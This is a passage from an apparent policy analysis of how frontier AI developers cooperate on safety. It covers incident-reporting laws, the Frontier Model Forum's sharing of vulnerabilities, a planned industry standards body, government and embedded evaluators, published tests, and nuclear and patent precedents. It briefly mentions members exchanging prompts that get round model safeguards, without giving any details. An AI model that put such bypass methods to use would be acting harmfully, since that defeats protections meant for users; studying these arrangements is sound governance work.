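The five-day European deadline for cybersecurity breaches comes from a summary by the law firm BCLP. If the model had seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, B would have had two days, according to ALLAI (2025). The code also requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). If B resolved the incident on 30 April, the final report would be due by 29 June. In all three states, B would have to alert a suitable authority,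 such as the police, within 24 hours if there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White call New York's 72-hour reporting deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. California's longer deadline helps B little, because B has to meet the shortest deadline anyway. The reports are short, and B can reuse most of the text because all three states require the date, the reason the event qualifies and a plain description. Deciding whether the event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the expensive part, and two competent lawyers could easily disagree about it.

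Suppose that firm A's testers had noticed the break-in and warned B at 9 a.m. on Friday 26 February. In New York and Illinois, B's 72 hours to report start once it knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If A's warning was convincing enough, B's reports would have been due at 9 a.m. on Monday, just as its own engineers finished checking. A has no duty to report, because each law covers only a developer's own models. But B's lawyers might well prefer a partner that sends vaguer warnings or avoids sending them on Fridays.

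### Sharing with rivals and reporting to governments

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members exchange safety information, argues that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting duties. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes reporting, a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, from sharing, a continuing exchange that depends on trust.

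The Forum also says that in its own exchange, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share only information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They may use it only for safety and security, for instance to repair a filter or write a new test. Because these limits are set in advance, each pair of companies doesn't have to negotiate them separately. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples or numbers.

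The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow reporting duties, but firm B's case shows that the worry is reasonable. The problem probably affects few exchanges, because the state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of what the members share, such as a new way to get around a filter, would not qualify unless it had already led to serious harm. The conflict arises in the rare severe cases, where officials also have the most reason to want a prompt report.

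The Forum also objects to deadlines that a company can meet only if it has already found the root cause. The states avoid this problem by accepting a short first statement and letting developers amend it later. The EU code requires an analysis of the cause, but developers can complete it in the final report.

Fear of lawsuits is harder to remove. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but neither law stops a plaintiff from demanding them in court. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* casts doubt on whether this will hold in practice, though it notes that reporting a data breach under European privacy law does not automatically lead to penalties.

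Rivals also cannot learn from confidential incident reports, at least at first. California has to publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Because there are so few large developers, a detailed description could identify a company even without naming it. Officials may therefore leave out the details that another developer would need to prevent the same accident.

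Outside evaluators could soon have reporting duties of their own. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which registered evaluators would review each large developer and tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent dangers within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. Developers would file fewer reports if they had a single federal recipient, but they might be more guarded with evaluators who have to inform the government.

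### Can outsiders compare what developers publish?

SB 53 requires every framework to cover the same ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but it leaves the content to each developer. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document, so readers now have to reconcile two texts from one company.

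Comparing companies is harder. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, including "High" for those that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open unprecedented ones. The framework that xAI published in August 2025 instead required its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. A reader can't tell which company is stricter, because OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while xAI's figure describes how often its safeguards fail on a particular set of questions.

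Publishing frameworks has nevertheless made it possible to accuse a developer of breaking its word. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The Midas Project could not have made this allegation without a published framework, but outsiders could not settle the dispute because it depended on what OpenAI had meant and on test results that OpenAI held.

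The reports that accompany new models are also hard to compare on safety. Every frontier developer must state a model's release date, languages and intended uses, which are easy to compare but of little use in judging danger. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but SB 53 prescribes no common test. Illinois requires these summaries in machine-readable form, which will help researchers collect them but won't make scores from different hacking tests comparable.

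The EU could go further, because the AI Act lets the Commission specify measurement methods that make technical documentation comparable. However, that documentation would go to officials, not to rivals. An easier option is already available, a template for safety frameworks from METR (2025) that marks the passages taken from the EU code. Two developers that used it could at least find the matching parts of each other's frameworks.

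In 2026 California passed two laws that begin to address the lack of verification. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Random Length News reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws, and in November released proposals for state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and wider incident reporting. A common pool of recognised auditors could save two developers from having to agree on an auditor themselves.

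The Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration France led in November 2026, has similar aims internationally. Its signatories said they would build a public repository of non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format so readers can compare models, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. The companies also promised early warnings of serious incidents and some independent testing. BetaKit counted six governments and ten companies among the signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

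The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that nothing in the text was objectionable but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. The repository might still do some good. If companies fill in the same form, customers can see what a company left blank and ask about it. But the form still has to be agreed on, and companies that have not signed the declaration will have no part in that decision unless they join.

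### What standards bodies learned about patents

Standards bodies have dealt for decades with members who withhold important information, usually about a patent on technology that the body is about to make standard.

Suppose a committee is choosing between two designs, and design X is worth $3 more per device than design Y. Before the vote, the owner of X can charge at most $3 more than the owner of Y, because the committee could otherwise choose Y. After the vote, manufacturers build factories around X. If changing to Y would now cost them $20 per device, the owner of X can charge up to $23 more. This is the hold-up problem that Williamson described, but here a whole industry depends on the owner.

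Rambus, which designs memory technology, is the best-known case. It belonged to JEDEC, the body that sets standards for memory chips, from 1992 to 1996. During that time it sought patents on features that JEDEC was discussing and did not tell the other members. After JEDEC adopted the features, Rambus demanded royalties from chipmakers.

Courts and regulators disagreed about whether Rambus had broken any rule. In 2003, a US appeals court ruled largely in Rambus's favour in its dispute with the chipmaker Infineon, and criticised "a staggering lack of defining details" in JEDEC's patent policy. The Federal Trade Commission decided in 2006 that Rambus had illegally monopolised the market. Another appeals court overturned that decision in 2008 because the Commission had not shown that JEDEC would have chosen different technology if it had known. In 2009, Rambus settled with the European Commission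 by agreeing to cap some of its royalties at 1.5% for five years. JEDEC's members had avoided the work of writing a precise rule, but companies and governments then spent most of a decade arguing over what the vague one meant.

VITA, a small body that writes standards for rugged computers such as those in military aircraft, adopted a much more precise rule. Members of a working group must make a reasonable effort to find their relevant patents and disclose them early. They must also make a binding declaration of the highest royalty and most restrictive terms they would ask for. A member that fails to disclose a patent must license it for free. The group may not negotiate the terms jointly, which would raise antitrust problems, but members can consider them when they vote. The Justice Department said in October 2006 that it did not intend to challenge the policy.

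Critics expected the policy to slow work down and drive patent owners away. Jorge Contreras tested this in *Technical Standards and Ex Ante Disclosure* (2013), using VITA's records and a survey of its members. He found little evidence that the policy had reduced the number or quality of standards, lengthened the process or taken up more of members' time, and some evidence of improvement. VITA is small and specialised, and other things changed over the same years, so the study is better evidence that such a rule can be harmless than that it speeds agreement. The IEEE, a much larger body, made the disclosure of maximum terms optional in 2007. Few patent owners disclosed them, so unravelling did not happen even though each owner knew its own terms.

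### Which rules save negotiation?

VITA's rule replaces bargaining because it sets what members must reveal, when, and what happens if they don't. A committee writing a shared AI safety test could try something similar. Before a vote, each developer would reveal whether it had already run the proposed test, how its released models scored, and the strictest limits it would put on other testers' access. Members could then see who stood to gain from the proposal, and would not have to negotiate access after choosing a test that depended on it.

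The rule would be harder to enforce than VITA's because a test result can stay on a company's servers forever, whereas a patent is a public document that somebody will eventually find. The committee would need the right to audit members' test records, or would have to limit the rule to facts that other members could check by testing released models.

The incident reports mostly shift costs rather than reduce them. Officials learn about a danger, which may be well worth the expense, but the developer pays its lawyers, the state pays staff to read the reports, and two rivals negotiating a test share no more facts than before. The Illinois audit comes closer to reducing costs. If developer A accepts an auditor's finding that developer B followed its own framework, A doesn't need to negotiate a right to inspect B. That works only if B's framework contains commitments that A cares about.

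Lawmakers could save developers more with two small changes to the reporting laws. If the three states and the EU accepted the same form at one address, firm B would write one report for all five recipients. If a developer had two working days to check a rival's warning before the 72 hours began, its lawyers would have less reason to discourage warnings. Some companies would use the extra days to stall, so the 24-hour rule for immediate danger should stay.

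## Which costs less: bilateral deals, a shared body, outside evaluators or published tests?

A shared body could spare a developer from signing a separate contract with every rival. If *n* companies negotiate in pairs, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, but they need only *n* if each joins a shared body instead. For six companies, that means six agreements rather than 15.

The body also has a fixed cost, because someone has to hire staff, rent computing power and write the rules. If every agreement costs the same amount *a*, a body with fixed cost *F* is cheaper when

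*F* < *a* × *n*(*n* − 3)/2

The table assumes that each agreement costs $1 million and that the body costs another $12 million to set up. Both figures are invented.

| Companies | Agreements in pairs | Cost in pairs, $ million | Cost with a body, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| 7 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| 9 | 36 | 36 | 21 |

A shared body costs less than bilateral deals only when at least seven companies take part. Three companies can never save money by setting one up, because they need three agreements either way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore need another reason to do it, such as wanting one standard for everybody or expecting more members.

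Template contracts reduce the cost of bilateral deals more than the cost of a shared body. If every contract after the first costs only $0.3 million because lawyers can copy most of it, the shared body becomes cheaper only once 11 companies take part. Companies also don't need a contract with every other company. Six companies could form a ring in which each exchanges tests with two neighbours. This would give every company two outside testers with six contracts and no fixed cost, although nobody would run the same test on all six models.

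The formula also leaves out the added difficulty of reaching an agreement with a shared body rather than with one rival. A text that six companies will sign is usually harder to write than a text for two, and the industry's existing body took a long time to produce its first.

### The Frontier Model Forum's record

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Its members signed their information-sharing agreement 20 months later, in March 2025. The Forum had spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers on what members could share and which legal protections they needed (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

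A year is a long time for one agreement, but this one covers six developers, who would otherwise have needed 15 bilateral agreements. Each company's lawyers would have handled five negotiations.

The agreement defines three kinds of information that members share. Vulnerabilities include prompts that get round a model's safeguards and tampering with training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and the information shared includes details of who might be behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons. Only members take part. While still preparing the agreement, the Forum also made sure that researchers at other companies heard about weaknesses Anthropic had published and OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models.

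In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of successful attacks and better safety protocols. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers. The Forum's public list of updates, *FMF Information Sharing*, has no entry about how that trial went.

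Outsiders can't verify how many warnings members have sent, how quickly they sent them, whether anyone fixed a model as a result, or whether a member withheld its worst finding. The Forum could publish the number of warnings and the typical time to a fix without revealing any attack. Until it does, outsiders know that rivals can agree on rules for sharing but have little idea how much they share. The agreement doesn't require members to open their models to each other, so it avoids most of the costs of cross-testing.

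### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more powerful standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Their working group has met repeatedly since July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reported that the talks began well before Dario Amodei's September essay.

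The planned body is modelled on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that polices American brokerage firms. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, and the three companies originally wanted federal oversight too. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled because a draft executive order lacked enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

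SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, who could join or how to define a frontier model. These choices largely determine the fixed cost. An office that certifies auditors might need a few dozen people. But Demis Hassabis, whose proposal started the talks, wants large-scale testing and expects the industry to provide most of the "substantial" funding, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

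The shortlist of possible science advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, though the working group had not yet contacted everyone on its lists. Barnes knows the subject as well as anyone, but METR is an auditor, and SAFA would certify auditors. Those auditors would also examine the developers that pay for SAFA. With so few experts in the field, some overlap is probably unavoidable, so SAFA would need rules about who abstains from which decisions.

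SAFA is best treated as a plan that has taken five months so far. In late September, The Information was still describing it as a plan, and Stan noted that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers. None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December. At least one news aggregator has reported an October 2026 launch, apparently in error.

Meta opposes a shared standards body. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against one (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). He has argued publicly that competition and legal liability already give each company enough reason to be careful (CNA, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*). For example, Meta delayed its Muse agent to improve security, without asking other companies to do the same.

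This argument is serious when customers can see the harm or courts can trace it, because the company responsible will pay. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that would cost more than any company could pay, or for a danger that nobody notices until several models share it. Meta's absence would also hurt a standard more than a warning system, because a company that stays out of a standard can undercut its members.

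Meta was willing to sign a looser agreement on 29 September, when it joined Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia in a voluntary White House accord. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to oversee them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. They also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes these meetings as potentially the most important part of the accord, because they might let the companies cooperate with less antitrust risk.

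The accord fits on one page. It has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) pointed out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies then agreed in December to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

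Other developers' promises have been quick to negotiate for the same reason. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia accepted ten principles for responsible development about two months after talks began at Dumfries House in Scotland. The developers have postponed the expensive argument about what an auditor should count as a failure.

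### Testing by the government

Five developers already let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their unreleased models. This takes five agreements instead of the ten they would need if every pair of developers made its own, and taxpayers cover the fixed cost. CAISI can also run the same test on every company's models without showing one company's secrets to another.

CAISI's main weakness may be capacity. Industry insiders doubt that it has the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Some members of the SAFA working group therefore want to add tests to CAISI's. If they did so without dividing the work with CAISI, developers would have to arrange access twice and might get conflicting results. A larger CAISI budget would avoid the second negotiation,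 but companies can't arrange that themselves, and a later administration could cut it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic went further with METR, announcing on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The announcement came 33 days after Amodei promised to admit such evaluators, although the two organisations had already worked together for years, which must have sped this up.

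METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, and METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

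These tiers save some bargaining, because a new evaluator can accept a standard set of terms. But the number of contracts can grow quickly. Anthropic has also approached Accenture, Faculty and Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. If six developers each signed with five evaluators, they would need 30 contracts, twice as many as they would need to test each other. Each contract with an evaluator should be easier to negotiate than one between developers, since most evaluators don't sell a competing model.

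In an earlier study, METR analysed internal Anthropic data and interviewed employees from mid-August to late October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR needed inside access to learn this, because a rival could not have expected to see the information and tests of a public model would not have revealed it.

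Readers saw much less than METR did. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that a full explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is a good one, but both protect the same information, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the redactions.

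The team of six is also very small. Anthropic compares its members to bank examiners, who work in large teams. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that reading internal reports would take most of the team's time, and that whatever it missed would go unreviewed. METR would need many more staff to do the same work at six companies.

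Outside evaluators can also depend on the developers they evaluate. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access and free use of their models, which it needs for its research as well as its evaluations. A company could punish a critical report by withdrawing them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. A common fund would help if no single developer could cut off an evaluator.

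Outside evaluators can also face legal costs. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating a series of incidents involving AI agents and planned to demand testimony from METR as well as from the developers, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. A small non-profit may have to pay lawyers to answer such demands. It may want the developer to cover the bill, but that would weaken its independence.

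### Publishing the tests

A company that publishes a test needs no agreement with anyone. After the 2025 exercise, Anthropic's researchers thought publishing tests would scale better than closely coordinated testing. That October, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test another through conversation and a third to score the conversation. Anthropic had already used Petri with 111 starting instructions to test 14 leading models, including its own and its rivals'.

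Whoever publishes a test pays to write it and explain how to run it, and every user after that pays mainly for computing. If preparing a test for publication costs $500,000 and 20 developers use it, that comes to $25,000 each. Someone still has to pay the whole sum at the start, and a developer may prefer to spend the money on its own models rather than on a test that also benefits its rivals. Public or charitable funding would therefore suit this work well.

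Someone has to keep writing new questions for published tests as the old ones enter training data. Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen might help an attacker. Outsiders can run a published test only on models they can access, which usually means after release. A developer that runs the test privately can keep a bad score to itself.

### Which costs least for which job

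| Arrangement | Set-up time | Access | Secrecy | Comparability | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral deal | About three months in 2025, including the tests | Public models so far | A rival sees some answers or questions | Low when each side brings its own tests | A lawsuit, or an end to access |
| Shared body | 20 months for the Forum's agreement; SAFA unfinished after five | Shared warnings at the Forum; undecided at SAFA | One set of limits for all members | High if every member takes the same test | Expulsion or publicity |
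| CAISI | Agreements already exist | Unreleased models | Rivals see nothing | High if it uses the same tests throughout | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | 33 days from promise to access at Anthropic | Internal systems and staff | Evaluators see most things; readers see less | Low until other developers grant similar access | Publicity |
| Published tests | Almost none for users | Any model the user can reach | The questions become public | High if everyone runs the same version | None |

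Published tests are the cheapest way to compare ordinary behaviour in public models. For unreleased models, CAISI is probably the cheapest, because its agreements are already in place and reveal nothing to rivals. Embedded evaluators cost more for each company they examine, but they can find problems in how a developer works as well as in its models. Bilateral deals make most sense for a question that only two companies share, or for trying out a method that others might adopt later.

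Only a shared body could eventually hold all the leading developers to the same limits, but it would require the most negotiation. No existing arrangement lets anyone stop a release. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that in November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs. A law like that could give outsiders the access and authority that developers have so far been unwilling to grant each other.

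### The nuclear industry's precedent

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a body with real influence over its members, about nine months after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other operators to each plant to grade its performance. It shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, who dislike coming last in front of their peers, but doesn't publish them.

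The political scientist Joseph Rees called these companies *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also ties them together financially, since every reactor operator has to contribute if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. A mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a careless operator pays more even if it never has an accident.

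INPO still needed a regulator's backing. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after finding that control room operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. Peer pressure influenced people whom the regulator might not have, but it worked only after the plant had stopped earning money.

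A disaster at one AI developer could bring strict rules for all, as with the nuclear operators, but AI developers are in a harder position. Most electric utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so their engineers could help other plants without losing customers to them. INPO survived when many states later introduced competition, but by then it was well established. AI developers also release new models every few months and don't agree on how to measure the dangers, whereas reactors change slowly and their operators can track unplanned shutdowns and radiation doses.

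AI developers could copy the nuclear operators' financial ties more easily than their monopolies. If developers had to contribute to a common fund for damage caused by any of their models, each would have a reason to pay for inspections of the others. A developer's contribution could rise after a bad inspection. But developers would have to agree on how to share the cost, and outsiders would want to see more than INPO reveals. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the nuclear regulator to withhold INPO reports from the public. Secrecy helped operators speak frankly, but the public had to trust INPO without seeing its reports.

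### When cheaper cooperation does harm

Lower transaction costs can do harm in Kapelko's model, where a matchmaker helps labs pool computing power and data, but all these comparisons assume that lower costs are good.

If a lab does *T* years of safety research before deploying a system, the chance that the system is unsafe is e^(−*λT*), where *λ* measures how fast the research progresses. In an invented example, *λ* is 0.2, *T* is five years and an unsafe system would do $100 billion of damage. The chance is then 37%, and the expected damage is $37 billion. If two labs pool their resources and deploy one year earlier, the chance rises to 45% and the expected damage to $45 billion.

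Suppose the two labs would gain $3 billion from pooling. If the deal costs $4 billion to arrange, they won't make it. If an intermediary cuts that cost to $1 billion, they sign and gain a net $2 billion, but expected damage to everyone else rises by $8 billion, an increase that the higher transaction cost had prevented.

Kapelko proposes a fee equal to the added damage, here between $7 billion and $8 billion. The fee would stop this deal, but labs with more to gain would pay it, and the money would fund safety research. That research would have to raise the rate *λ* from 0.2 to 0.25 to make up for the lost year, because four years at 0.25 achieve as much as five at 0.2.

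The larger aim is to end a race in which labs deploy even when they expect to lose by it. An unsafe system harms the lab in second place as much as the leader, so the danger gives a lab no reason to let its rival go first. Suppose that going first costs an extra $10 billion and that the lab in second place earns a fifth of the system's value. Without the deal, each lab would rather be first once the system is worth $26 billion, but the winner can expect to gain only if it is worth more than $93 billion. Between those values, both labs race even though they expect a loss. With these figures, safety research would have to cut the chance of an unsafe system to about 3% for the race to be worthwhile at every value at which the labs would enter it.

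Kapelko proves that a steady flow of fees reaches the target in finite time, though not necessarily before a lab deploys its model. The proof also requires that little of the funded research makes models more capable. If too much of it does, arranging more deals won't make the scheme work.

Another problem with the fee is that labs will use the matchmaker only if it charges less than a direct deal would cost them. In the example, a direct deal costs $4 billion and the proper fee is at least $7 billion, so two labs with $10 billion to gain would deal directly. Kapelko would exclude such labs from future matches, but the calculation assumes that excluded labs can't cooperate at all, and these labs would already have cooperated without the matchmaker.

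The model doesn't apply directly to safety tests, because a test that uncovers a flaw usually gives a developer a reason to wait. But joint testing also spreads techniques between rivals, and it could speed up development if customers treated a pass as proof that an AI system was safe. It therefore makes sense to reduce the cost of safety exchanges specifically, rather than the cost of all cooperation. The Forum's rule that members may use shared information only for safety and security does this, to the extent that it can be enforced.

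### What shared standards cost smaller developers

In September, Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who agrees that AI needs guardrails, accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel. Some people in the industry also worry that SAFA could shut out competitors, especially those with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Part of the objection is that the same costs are a greater burden for a small company. SAFA could set its dues in proportion to revenue, but that would not reduce the cost of compliance. AI Central argues that the White House accord describes teams and committees that its signatories already have. If Congress turned the accord into law, smaller companies would have to build them from nothing.

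Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't monitor how they use it, restore safeguards they remove, or withdraw it. A standard that requires monitoring after release would in effect ban open weights, even if the developers who wrote it were thinking only of their own products.

The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies. SAFA's planners don't expect to include Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round of evaluations, but might include them later if their models become capable enough. A threshold based on capability is fairer than one based on size, because a dangerous model does the same harm whoever made it. The case for careful testing before release is also stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. But SAFA itself would set the threshold, and its founders would gain if a cheaper competitor had to be evaluated.

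Smaller developers have little to offer OpenAI in a bilateral exchange, but they can use a published test for the price of the computing. If a developer releases its model's weights, testers also don't need to negotiate access. A standard could therefore let such a developer meet its testing duties with results from any recognised evaluator, instead of setting up its own department.

These companies would still need a say in the rules. Open membership alone might not give them one, because large companies can afford to send more people, as the steel pipe makers did when they packed the vote on the electrical code. SAFA could reserve seats for smaller and open-weight developers, pay their expenses, and require their support for any rule that applies to them. That would slow agreement on standards, but it would also make it harder for the largest developers to write rules that only they can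 afford.
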